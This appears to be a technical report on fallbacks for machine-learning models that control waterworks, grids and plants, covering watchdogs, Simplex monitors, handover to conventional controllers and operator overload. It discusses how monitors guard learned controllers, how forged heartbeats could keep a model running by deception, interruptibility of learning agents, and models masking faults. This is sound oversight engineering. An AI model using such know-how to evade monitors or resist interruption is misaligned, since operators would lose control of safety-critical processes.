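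The design passes with 265 seconds to spare, but two assumptions need checking. First, the valve must be far enough away to close before the overdosed water reaches it. If the water passed the valve after 200 seconds, the valve would close too late to stop the first of the overdose. Second, the 1,200 seconds must apply at the highest flow, 600 cubic metres an hour. If that time was measured at 200 cubic metres an hour, the water would take only 400 seconds at the highest flow, and the design would fail the half rule badly.

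Engineers disagree about when to start counting the time available for a response. In a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis, its president, Ed Marszal, gives the example of a reactor whose coolant pump fails. Minutes may pass before the temperature sensor reaches the trip point, and the safety function can't act until it does. In January 2025 the IEC 61511 committee, of which Marszal is a member, was planning to base the requirement on the maximum equipment response time, a shorter period that starts when the sensor itself reaches the trip point. At the waterworks this period would be 1,200 − 180 = 1,020 seconds, of which the equipment would need 155. Both methods are sound if the designer counts the 180-second lag exactly once, but comparing 155 with 1,200 would leave it out.

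Marszal also rejects the half rule, since the response only has to be faster than the time available. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, explains that the margin allows for responses slowing with age as valves stick and sensors foul. Using half the time assumes that the response slows by 10% of its original value every year for ten years. If the analyser and valve did slow that much, they would take 360 and 240 seconds, and the total would be 635 seconds, which is over the 600-second limit but well within the 1,200 seconds available. Dearden considers 10% high for most equipment and suggests 0.5% a year for parts that don't foul, such as logic and electrical switches. Half is therefore a reasonable starting point for the valve but needlessly strict for a relay that cuts a pump's power.

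Equipment buyers need to divide the total response time among the components, because the valve's supplier needs to know the valve's share. Marszal's default is 10 seconds, with one second each for the sensor and the logic and eight for the valve. He estimates that a valve takes about one second to close per inch of diameter, so a 30-inch valve needs an exception.

### Grid frequency leaves no time for messages

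On a power grid the same budget shrinks to about a second. Spinning generators store energy, and the inertia constant H is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply their full rated output. If a fraction ΔP of generation disappears, the frequency f starts to fall at

f × ΔP / (2H)

The formula includes a 2 because the stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy. For a loss of 10% at 50 hertz with an H of 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / 8, or about 0.6 hertz per second. Relays set to start disconnecting customers at 49 hertz would do so after 1.6 seconds unless something else slowed the fall.

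A watchdog that waits for three 10-second heartbeats is too slow for frequency support, and so is a control centre that polls its sites every 5 seconds. Only a device that measures the frequency locally and acts on its own can respond in time. A battery that supports frequency should therefore keep its local rule active at all times, while the model slowly adjusts that rule.

Demand can also fall suddenly. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reports a NERC alert about large computing loads that cut their consumption or cause oscillations within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses".

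### False alarms, bursts and forgeries

A watchdog with a short timeout detects a loss sooner but also triggers more unnecessary fallbacks. One heartbeat every 10 seconds is about 3.15 million a year. If each has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the expected number of runs of k consecutive missed heartbeats is roughly 3.15 million × 0.01^k per year.

| Misses before fallback | Waiting time | False fallbacks |
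|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 seconds | 315 a year |
| 3 | 30 seconds | 3 a year |
| 4 | 40 seconds | 1 in about 30 years |

Waiting for a fourth miss raises the waterworks' total from 335 to 345 seconds and removes 99% of the false fallbacks. The extra 10 seconds are worth adding because the waterworks had 265 to spare. Without this change, a utility with 100 such sites would have nearly one false fallback a day, and its staff might start disabling the watchdogs.

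Real links rarely lose messages independently. Rain weakens a radio signal for minutes, and a router takes a while to restart. Suppose the average loss is still 1%, but after one lost heartbeat the next has a 50% chance of being lost too. About 15,800 runs of losses then begin each year, and a quarter of them reach three misses, causing about 3,900 false fallbacks a year instead of three. Requiring a fourth miss only halves that number. To get back to one false fallback in 30 years, the watchdog would have to wait for 20 misses, or 200 seconds. The waterworks could just about accept this, since the total would be 505 seconds. More frequent heartbeats don't help much with bursts, because a two-minute router restart triggers any watchdog with a timeout shorter than two minutes.

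A designer should therefore log the gaps on the actual link for a few months and set the timeout from their lengths, not from the average loss. The waterworks could also match the waiting time to the consequences of a false alarm. Switching the pumps to the level controller after 40 seconds uses a little extra electricity, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. Closing the valve cuts off customers, so it can wait the full 200 seconds.

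An intruder who can block heartbeats can trigger the fallback at will, so the fallback has to be a state the plant can tolerate repeatedly. If the intruder can also forge heartbeats, the watchdog won't detect that the control room is cut off, however many missed heartbeats it waits for. Sequence numbers are easy to predict, and a CRC is designed to catch accidental damage, so anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid one. A safer heartbeat answers a fresh random number from the receiver and carries a cryptographic code made with a secret key, which prevents an intruder from replaying an old heartbeat or guessing a valid one.

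But an intruder who controls the control-room computer also has the key. A permission that expires on a fixed date limits how long the intruder can keep the model running by deception, and the chlorine trip works regardless.

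## Hand control from the model to a conventional controller and back

When a watchdog timer expires, the conventional controller takes over the process in whatever state the model left it. If a tank is seconds from overflowing, the controller can't prevent the overflow even if the handover works perfectly. The rule that the model must keep the process in states from which the conventional controller can recover therefore needs an exact boundary and a device to enforce it.

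### Two controllers and a monitor

Engineers usually transfer control between the model and a conventional controller using the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A high-performance controller, which need not be proven correct, runs the process most of the time, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor reads the state of the process and selects which controller's output reaches the equipment. Simplex belongs to a wider family of designs called runtime assurance.

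*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The monitor in such a design rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the rest through, so it doesn't need to assess whether a command is a good one.

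This arrangement, like the chlorine trip, means engineers don't have to verify the neural network. Sha lists three things to verify instead: that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that the simple part still works under every fault the designer has assumed. At the waterworks, the level controller and the monitor could run in the local PLC, with the model on a separate computer. The chlorine trip stays as it was, because a monitor inside the ordinary control system gets only the limited safety credit described earlier.

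The same kind of monitor could guard a language model, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda in which such models help with perception and planning and do not control anything directly. A Simplex layer guards the learned controller that runs the equipment.

### The recoverable set and the switching rule

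The recoverable set contains every state from which the conventional controller can keep the process safe without help. For the tank, a state is mostly the water level, and the safe levels are between 0 and 2,000 cubic metres.

Suppose the monitor and the pumps together need 90 seconds to detect a problem, switch and stop the flow. In the worst case, the model is running the pumps at 600 cubic metres an hour while customers draw 200, a net inflow of 400. In 90 seconds the tank gains 400 × 90 ÷ 3,600 = 10 cubic metres, so the switch must come at 1,990 cubic metres or lower.

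The lower limit depends on what else might go wrong. If demand never exceeds 500, the level controller can always outpump it, and the monitor only has to allow for the 12.5 cubic metres that customers draw in 90 seconds with the pumps off. But the burst main raises demand to 900, which is 300 more than full pumping can supply, so no level can last indefinitely. The designer then has to assume, for instance, that a crew will isolate the burst within an hour of the switch. The level controller needs 300 cubic metres at takeover to last that hour. Another 22.5 could drain away before it takes over, so the model has to hand over at 322.5.

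A recoverable set is thus specific to one controller, one set of equipment and one list of disturbances. It shrinks, for example, if one of the two pumps breaks. Basic Simplex assumes that the hardware works. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a second switching rule, based on an uncertainty monitor, to deal with some physical failures.

Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, state the switching rule in general form. If Δt is the time until the monitor's next decision, the model may keep control only if

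- no state that the process could reach within Δt is unsafe, and
- every state it could be in at the end of Δt is recoverable.

The proof starts with the process in a recoverable state. At each decision, either the next state is certain to be recoverable too, or the conventional controller takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable. A watchdog can therefore fire at any moment, and the process will be in a state the conventional controller can handle.

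Yang and colleagues apply the rule to a small tank whose water level, in arbitrary units, is unsafe at 0 or below and at 11 or above. They calculate a recoverable range from 0.0384 to 10.9709. With a decision every 0.5 time units, a controller that raises the level at 1 unit per unit of time has to hand over once the level passes 10.4709. In their model of the conventional controller, one more unit of water flows in while the pump shuts down. The example omits this inflow for the advanced controller, which sets the level's rate of change directly. If a machine-learning model ran the same pump, the designer would need to subtract that unit from the handover level as well, or the tank would overflow even if the switch happened on time.

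The definition also sets no deadline for recovery. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing backup designs for ignoring how quickly the process must return to a safe course. A deadline matters a good deal for chlorine, because if the dose takes six hours to return to normal, people can drink wrongly dosed water in the meantime.

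### When one number isn't enough

A reactor monitor has to track at least the temperature and how fast it is changing, and separate limits on each can miss a dangerous combination. Engineers often look for a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like measure that is zero at the target state and falls under the conventional controller. If V falls throughout the region where V ≤ c, the process can't leave that region under conventional control. If the whole region is also within the safe limits, it is part of the recoverable set, and the monitor can use its edge as the switching line.

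Suppose the analysis of a reactor's temperature loop gives

V = (e/10)² + (r/2)²

with a switching line at V = 1, where e is the number of degrees above target and r is the rise in degrees per minute. At 8 degrees above target and steady, V is 0.64 and the model may continue. At 6 degrees above target but rising by 1.6 a minute, V is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the monitor switches, although the reactor is cooler than in the first case.

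A control barrier function h measures the remaining margin instead, and limits how fast a command may use it up:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the tank, h is the free space, 2,000 minus the level. With α at 0.5 per hour, net inflow may be at most half the free space per hour. This limit is 300 at a level of 1,400 and 50 at a level of 1,900. If the model sets inflow to 600 while demand is 200, a safety filter built on this rule cuts inflow to 500 in the first case and 250 in the second.

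The filter limits the model's commands but leaves the model in control. That is attractive while people are supervising, but the system still needs a way to switch to the conventional controller when they aren't. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) adds that filters can make the output fluctuate rapidly near the boundary and, for some nonlinear systems, need calculations that may not finish in time. The paper also reviews blending, which mixes the two controllers' outputs in gradually changing proportions. Blending gives smoother commands, but two commands that are each sensible can cancel out when mixed.

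### How much margin real equipment needs

Jäger and colleagues then tested a Simplex design on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path. Every 50 milliseconds, the monitor predicted the robot's next position and switched to a conventional steering controller if that position lay outside the recoverable set. The researchers simulated a failure of the high-performance controller by reversing its steering command. They varied how many steps ahead the monitor predicted, and ran the test in a simulation that used the same equations as their proof, in a more realistic one with wheel slip and sensor noise, and on the robot itself. The table shows the largest deviation from the path in metres. The last two columns are for circular paths.

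| Prediction | Same equations as the proof | Realistic simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

The one-step monitor passed all 4,000 runs of the first simulation but failed on the real robot in every configuration. The proof was sound, but its equations did not account for the robot's wheels slipping. There were few real trials, with only 5 to 10 injected faults planned per configuration, so a 15-step prediction has been enough so far but should not be treated as a safe value. The monitor then used a 12-step prediction to guard a neural network trained on recordings of a person driving, and the robot strayed no more than 0.41 metres in three runs.

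The comparable step at the waterworks would be to measure how far the level rises after a deliberate switch, and to use that figure if it exceeds the calculated 10 cubic metres. The factor of 15 itself should not be applied to a tank, which is much slower and easier to predict than a skidding robot.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that used a cautious estimate of the recoverable set instead of a prediction. It checked a pendulum every 2 milliseconds while a neural network kept the pendulum upright. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the conventional controller in time. The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee would need a one-step prediction, which they left out for lack of computing time, but they saw no failures caused by leaving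 it out. The monitor also switched if the network's output was late. This was a real possibility, since the slowest of 10,000 responses took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds allowed.

With a wide margin, the conventional controller takes over when it doesn't need to. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car passing an obstacle in the neighbouring lane. With an ordinary safety layer, which couldn't tell which lane the obstacle was in, the car finished only 1 run in 10. When the layer could use a neural network's lane detection, the car finished 7 in 10, still without a collision.

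Their proof allows this only if the learned output is independent of the function under guard, which rules out any output that the guarded function depends on. At the waterworks, a learned demand forecast would mean the monitor needn't always use worst-case demand. But if the flow model uses the same forecast, one bad forecast could cause errors in both. A fixed worst-case demand is the safer choice there, although it causes some unnecessary switches.

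### The handover itself

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, treats a transfer of control as a process that takes time, has a cost and can go wrong partway. A controller engages by taking over a set of control points, the places where commands enter a system, and disengages by releasing them. For the tank, the control points are the flow set point and the chlorine dose, and a designer could apply the specification's terms like this:

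1. The watchdog or the monitor triggers the transfer.
2. The PLC checks that the level sensor and pumps respond. If they don't, it goes to the next fallback.
3. The model disengages: the PLC stops accepting its values for flow and dose.
4. The conventional controllers engage and take over both control points.
5. The PLC confirms that the flow follows the new command, logs the event and raises an alarm.

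Steps 3 and 4 should happen within one control cycle. A gap would leave the pumps without a command, and an overlap would let two controllers overwrite each other's commands.

The new controller should normally start from the old one's output, a practice engineers call bumpless transfer. Suppose a model with direct control is running a pump at 60% speed, and a PID loop takes over with an error of 5 and a Kp of 2. The proportional term contributes 10. If the integral term starts at zero, the pump drops instantly from 60% to 10%, which can send a pressure wave through the pipes. Setting the integral term to 50 at takeover avoids the drop.

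Fieldbus devices have offered this kind of handover for decades. *Redundancy Concepts in FOUNDATION Fieldbus H1* (Boyd and Vreeland, 1999) describes how a PID block in ROut mode prepares to take over from a host computer by monitoring the host's output and the valve's feedback and continually recalculating its internal values.

Without such tracking, an idle PID loop can wind up. Suppose its set point is a level of 70%, the model holds the level at 60%, and Ki is 0.1 per minute. The loop's output isn't reaching the pumps, so the error stays at 10 and adds 1 point to the integral term every minute. After eight hours the term is 480, although the pumps can use only 0 to 100. When the loop takes over, it runs the pumps at full speed and keeps them there long after the level has passed 70%. Even with the tank full and an error of −30, the term would need more than two hours to come back down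 to 100, though the proportional term would help a little. Tracking prevents this, and so does a cap on the integral term.

The incoming controller should not match the previous output when that output is dangerous. With 1,990 cubic metres in the tank, a smooth start from full pumping would keep filling it. The pumps have to slow down at once. If they ramp from 600 to 0 over a minute to protect the pipes, the tank gains another 2.2 cubic metres before inflow falls below demand, so the switching line has to move down by that amount.

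### Giving control back

If the monitor returned control to the model as soon as the level fell to 1,989, demand of 200 would remove that cubic metre in 18 seconds with the pumps off, and the model would put it back in 9. The pumps would switch off and on about 3,200 times a day. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out equipment. If control returns to the model only when the level reaches 1,600, a full cycle takes nearly three hours, so there are about eight a day. Nesti and colleagues used a gap of the same kind for their pendulum. Control passed from the neural network when V reached 1 and returned to it only when V fell below 0.1.

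The size of the gap matters less in some systems. Jäger and colleagues returned control at 80%, 90% or 100% of a threshold that was already well inside the recoverable set, and found no systematic difference.

A safe water level is enough reason to return control to the model only if an unsafe level caused the switch. After a loss of oversight, the level may have been safe throughout, so someone should confirm that the link is steady, an operator is present, the installed model is the expected version, and its sensors match independent readings. A model that uses the last two hours of measurements also needs two hours of good data before it resumes control. During that time, it can calculate set points without applying them, so that an operator can compare them with the conventional controller's actions.

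For the rover in their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues likewise required a person to acknowledge a safety stop before the neural network could drive again. The "no return" version of mode shedding imposes the same requirement on a fieldbus loop. A plant might return control automatically after the model reaches a limit in ordinary operation, but lock the model out after the third time in a day, since a model that keeps reaching the limit probably has a fault.

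### Cooling systems and a chemical plant

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known industrial case. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends back commands, which a local control system checks against its own limits. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically fails over to a "neutral state", smoothly, to prevent sudden changes. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the site's existing rules then take over.

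The failover that Gamble and Gao describe resembles Simplex, except that it follows a constraint violation, while a Simplex monitor switches before one. Switching afterwards is acceptable if the constraint leaves enough margin before servers overheat. Gamble and Gao report energy savings of about 30% but don't define the neutral state or say how often failovers happened, so their account is better evidence of what Google built than of how well the fallback works.

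DeepMind and Google later published much more detail about a related system for commercial buildings, which they tested with Trane Technologies, a building controls supplier. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of about 9% at a university and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane modified its building management system to switch safely between its own fixed rules and the model's recommendations. The modified system could also alter recommendations before they reached the equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that control returns to the fixed rules when the model can find no safe action.

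To compare the two controllers fairly, the researchers alternated between them, often a day at a time. This also exercised the fallback far more often than switching only in emergencies would.

Yokogawa's chemical-plant case is different because the plant had no good conventional controller to fall back on. In early 2022 the company's reinforcement-learning system controlled valves on a distillation column for 35 days at a Japanese plant then owned by JSR. By Yokogawa's account, neither PID loops nor more advanced conventional control had managed the task, and operators had been setting the valves by hand. The plant, by then part of ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023, and the gas plant at Fadhili followed. Yokogawa does not seem to have published a switching rule or a handover test for the column. The natural fallback there is for operators to set the valves by hand again,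 so keeping them in practice is part of the safety design. A designer in the same position who can't count on operators needs a shutdown sequence, and the recoverable set becomes the states from which that sequence still works.

### What changes when the controller has learned its behaviour

An optimising model tends to find states that the old controller never reached. One of Google's operators told Gamble and Gao that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal. That may have been harmless, but the on-site rules came from experience with normal temperatures, and someone has to check that they still work if they take over at colder ones. Google restricted its system to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings. At the waterworks, the equivalent loss is the 322.5 cubic metres, about 16% of the tank, that the model may not use.

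If that stored water is worth money, the model will learn to operate close to the minimum reserve, where small errors matter more. If a level sensor read 20 cubic metres too high, the conventional controller would take over with 280 cubic metres instead of the 300 it needs. The designer should add the sensor's possible error to the margin.

Confidence scores can miss wrong outputs. Google's system discards actions in which it has low confidence. The system for commercial buildings trains several neural networks from different random starting points and uses disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. But the networks share their training data, so they may agree on the same wrong answer. Nesti and colleagues point out that a tiny malicious change to an input can produce a wrong output with very high confidence, and Bansal and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can flag doubtful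 outputs but don't guarantee anything. A low score is a good reason to switch to the conventional controller, but the system should also switch whenever the monitor calls for it, however high the score. A range check on the inputs would catch the burst main, but not an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

Overrides can also distort what a model learns. Suppose the model requests a flow of 600 cubic metres an hour into a tank, a limiter reduces it to 450, and the training log records only the 600. If demand is 200, the model learns that a command of 600 adds a net 250 cubic metres an hour to the tank, when an actual flow of 600 would add 400. If someone later relaxes the limiter enough to allow 600, the tank will fill 60% faster than the model predicts. The log therefore needs to record both the requested and the limited flow, and which controller was in charge.

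Interruptions can also distort learning in a subtler way, through how the algorithm assigns credit. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong examined whether interruptions teach a learning system to avoid or seek them. They found that Q-learning, which scores an action as if the best available action will follow, can still learn the right behaviour, but Sarsa, which scores an action using the one actually taken next, needs a correction. The commercial cooling system learns from the energy use and sensor readings that follow each action over a set period. If the fixed rules took over partway through that period, their results would be attributed to the model's action unless engineers removed them from the data. This is an inference from the method, and Luo and colleagues don't report such an effect.

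The monitor also keeps the consequences of bad decisions out of the training data. If it always takes over at 1,990, the data will never contain an overflow, and a model retrained every day, as the cooling model was, may not learn to avoid pumping hard at 1,980. Penalizing the model for each takeover at the edge of the recoverable set would correct this. Takeovers caused by a broken link should carry no penalty, since the model did not cause them.

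Some of these difficulties disappear if the model never controls the process directly. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu (2026) used a learning agent to search for good operating parameters in a simulated industrial process, then passed the results to a simple PID controller. In that simulation, the combination matched the best learning agent's performance and kept the PID controller's reliability. If a plant built this way loses the model, the PID loop keeps running with its current settings, so no handover is needed. Those settings will slowly go out of date, and a fixed rule still has to check each new set before the loop uses it.

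## Plan for operators who are absent, overloaded or out of practice

Some fallbacks rely on a person, such as operators setting the valves on Yokogawa's distillation column by hand again. This works only if an operator is there, can see the process, has time for it and still knows how to run it. Any of these conditions can fail on its own, and each failure needs a different response.

| Situation | What the model should do | What the equipment should do |
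|---|---|---|
| Nobody is on site, but the control room can see the plant | Continue within its limits | Reach a stable state and stay there without anyone touching it |
| The operator cannot see the plant | Hand over to the conventional controller | Refuse new set points from the control room until its view returns |
| The operator has more requests than time | Stop waiting after a set time and take an action chosen in advance | Keep the local controllers running while requests queue |
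| The operator no longer knows how to run the plant by hand | Hand over to a conventional controller, never straight to manual | Shut down automatically if no such controller works and stopping is safe |

If the control room is empty too, the model needs the narrower limits and the timer described earlier.

### Count the crews before relying on them

Suppose a storm disrupts 40 remote pumping stations, each with a tank like the one in the earlier examples, and the utility has four crews. A visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. Each crew has ten stations to visit, so it finishes the last one after 7.5 hours. If the pumps are stuck at full flow at night, the tanks overflow in 1.5 hours. By then the crews have dealt with eight stations at best, and the other 32 tanks overflow.

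A plan to send people works only if

(stations ÷ crews, rounded up) × time per visit ≤ time until harm

The utility can hire more crews, but it can also choose a fallback that gives the existing ones more time:

| What the pumps do until a crew arrives, at night | Time until harm | Stations that 4 crews reach in time | Crews needed for all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold full pumping | 1.5 hours | 8 | 20 |
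| Fixed flow of 350 | 4 hours | 20 | 8 |
| No power | 7 hours | 36 | 5 |
| Local level controller | No fixed limit | All, if the controllers work | Only enough for the failures |

If the level controller fails at one station in ten, each crew makes one visit and finishes in 45 minutes. These figures hold only while demand stays at its night-time level. They also exclude the time needed to notice the problem and call people in, and 45 minutes may be optimistic when roads are flooded. Timing a drill gives a better estimate than working from a map.

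Crews may also have to return to the same station repeatedly. Suppose the level controllers have all failed and a crew can only switch the pumps on or off. To keep a tank between 1,000 and 1,600 cubic metres at night, the crew has to run the pumps for 1.5 hours and then turn them off for three. Each station therefore needs two visits every 4.5 hours, which comes to 80 visits across the network. Four crews can make only 24 in that time, so the utility would need 14 crews on the night shift.

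Being able to run equipment by hand helped some of the American water utilities that attackers locked out of their PLCs in July 2026. But manual operation ties up staff, because someone standing at a pump can't also repair the controller or check the next site. Enercon's technicians had similar extra work in 2022, when they had to visit turbines in person. The Polish heating plant fared better because its staff could reload the control logic from backups. For a small utility, a tested backup may be cheaper than extra crews.

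### An operator who cannot see the plant

An operator with a blank screen may still be able to send commands and may rely on the last readings. If those showed a low tank level, the operator might raise the flow into a tank that has since filled. One way to prevent this is to attach to each set-point command the sequence number of the latest measurement the control room received. The local controller then rejects the command if the number is too old. It should still accept an order to leave model control, which is safe to give without current readings.

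When the screen comes back, the operator has data but does not yet understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once works from minimal information. The conventional controller should therefore keep running the process for a while after the screen comes back. If it can't, the tank needs 200 cubic metres of spare room to hold half an hour of net inflow at 400 cubic metres an hour.

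Bainbridge also gives a rough rule for when a person can be the fallback. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. A person can take over if the process can be left alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Bainbridge also endorses wiring the main measurements directly to their own displays. Such a simple level gauge would have been useful in Ohio in 2003, when the computer screens froze.

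### When every machine asks at once

The clearest example of request overload comes from road transport rather than industry. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. 829 of Waymo's driverless taxis were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer.

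Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that this worked for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a count that includes ordinary traffic jams. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

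The telephone line for the emergency services also jammed. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the same regulator, lists 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo. One lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, though it could not fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

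Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution in its early days and says it worked in smaller outages. One stopped car at an intersection is a small nuisance, but dozens can block the streets that a tow truck needs.

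Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio works as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they can all need it within the same hour.

The same thing can happen to the 40 pumping stations. Suppose one operator needs three minutes to answer a question and each station sends two questions a day, which adds up to four hours of work a day. If a storm makes all the stations send a question at once, the last answer comes after two hours. A tank filling at full flow overflows after an hour and a half, so ten stations get their answer too late. A second operator would solve this, unless each station sends another question every half hour. Then 80 questions arrive each hour, two operators can answer 40, and the queue grows until the storm ends.

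A more robust design gives every request a deadline and an action that is safe if no answer comes. If the model sends a request to raise the chlorine dose and nobody replies within ten minutes, the dose stays as it is. If the request is to stop the pumps because the tank has reached 1,900 cubic metres, the level controller should take over at the deadline, since the pumps keep running in the meantime.

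The utility can also limit how many requests reach the operator. Someone who answers one every three minutes can clear 30 in an hour and a half, so a cap of 15 leaves a reasonable margin, and the remaining stations go straight to their fallback. Or the software can group requests by cause, so that the operator answers one question about the whole district. Similarly, Waymo staff can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they ask less often. A sudden rise in requests now also triggers an internal alert. Waymo reports no test results for either change. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so help that treats each vehicle separately may not clear the jam. Pumping stations that feed one another have the same problem, so the operator needs to see them together.

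*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) also proposes sending requests to reviewers according to how busy they are at that moment, which their software can already measure. This helps if some reviewers have time to spare, but in a regional storm probably none will.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms from AI add to operators' load, and advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Suppose a model checks each of the 40 stations every ten minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks. It will produce about 58 false alarms a day. If there is one real fault a week, operators will see about 400 false alarms for every real one and will soon stop checking the alarms.

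Too few alarms can also be a problem. Bainbridge pointed out that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. A learned model may hide faults even better, for example by running a worn pump a little faster each week. The alarm system should therefore monitor the pump speed needed for a given flow as well as the water level. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously". They can do so and still fail gracefully, as the agencies want, if the process keeps running smoothly while a loud alarm signals that the model has failed.

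### Skills that fade while the automation works

*Ironies of Automation* argues that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. This skill fades without use, so someone who has only watched screens for five years may be a beginner again. Knowledge of the process fades too, and classroom teaching without practice doesn't replace it. Yet operators mostly take over when something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Plants whose automation rarely fails may therefore need the most training, because their operators get the least practice.

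Watching doesn't preserve these skills, and people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watch for rare events longer than about half an hour.

Direct measurements of skill loss caused by AI are still scarce, and the best known comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients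 could explain part of the drop. There has since been at least one prospective trial on the question, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

The evidence from aviation is closer to plant operation. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, in which recent flying was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Other simulator work found that pilots who rely on automation keep their hand control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If the same is true of plant operators, those who practise only the pump controls are neglecting the thinking skills, which fade faster.

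People overseeing AI can also miss a wrong answer because it looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a fault that failed the automatic checks in another third, and had a silent fault, which passed the checks, in the rest. Participants were warned that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent faults. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The factor of ten that safety calculations usually allow for operators depends on an alarm, which a silent fault does not trigger.

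Skill in the underlying work seemed to help. Advanced programmers (only seven people) fixed 57% of the silent faults, and beginners (only six) fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants did better right after a visible failure, fixing 12 of 24 silent faults, but when one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The 1 of 11 comes from six people, and the task was code review, so the exact size of the effect shouldn't be applied to plant operation. But a single visible failure probably won't keep an operator alert for long.

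Owners also have an incentive to let staff skills decline. In an economic model by Gan and Gan, an organisation pays for staff practice and for missed errors. With a weak automatic checker, staff and checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and staff alone still catch 75% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, together they catch 99.3%, but the organisation stops paying for routine practice, and staff alone catch only 21.5% when the checker first fails. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a saving that looks sensible can remove the fallback. Training that starts after the failure comes too late for the first errors.

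Some regulators therefore require a minimum amount of practice. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed reactor operator in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before resuming. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. These rules fit the finding about recent flying, but nobody seems to have established how much practice is enough.

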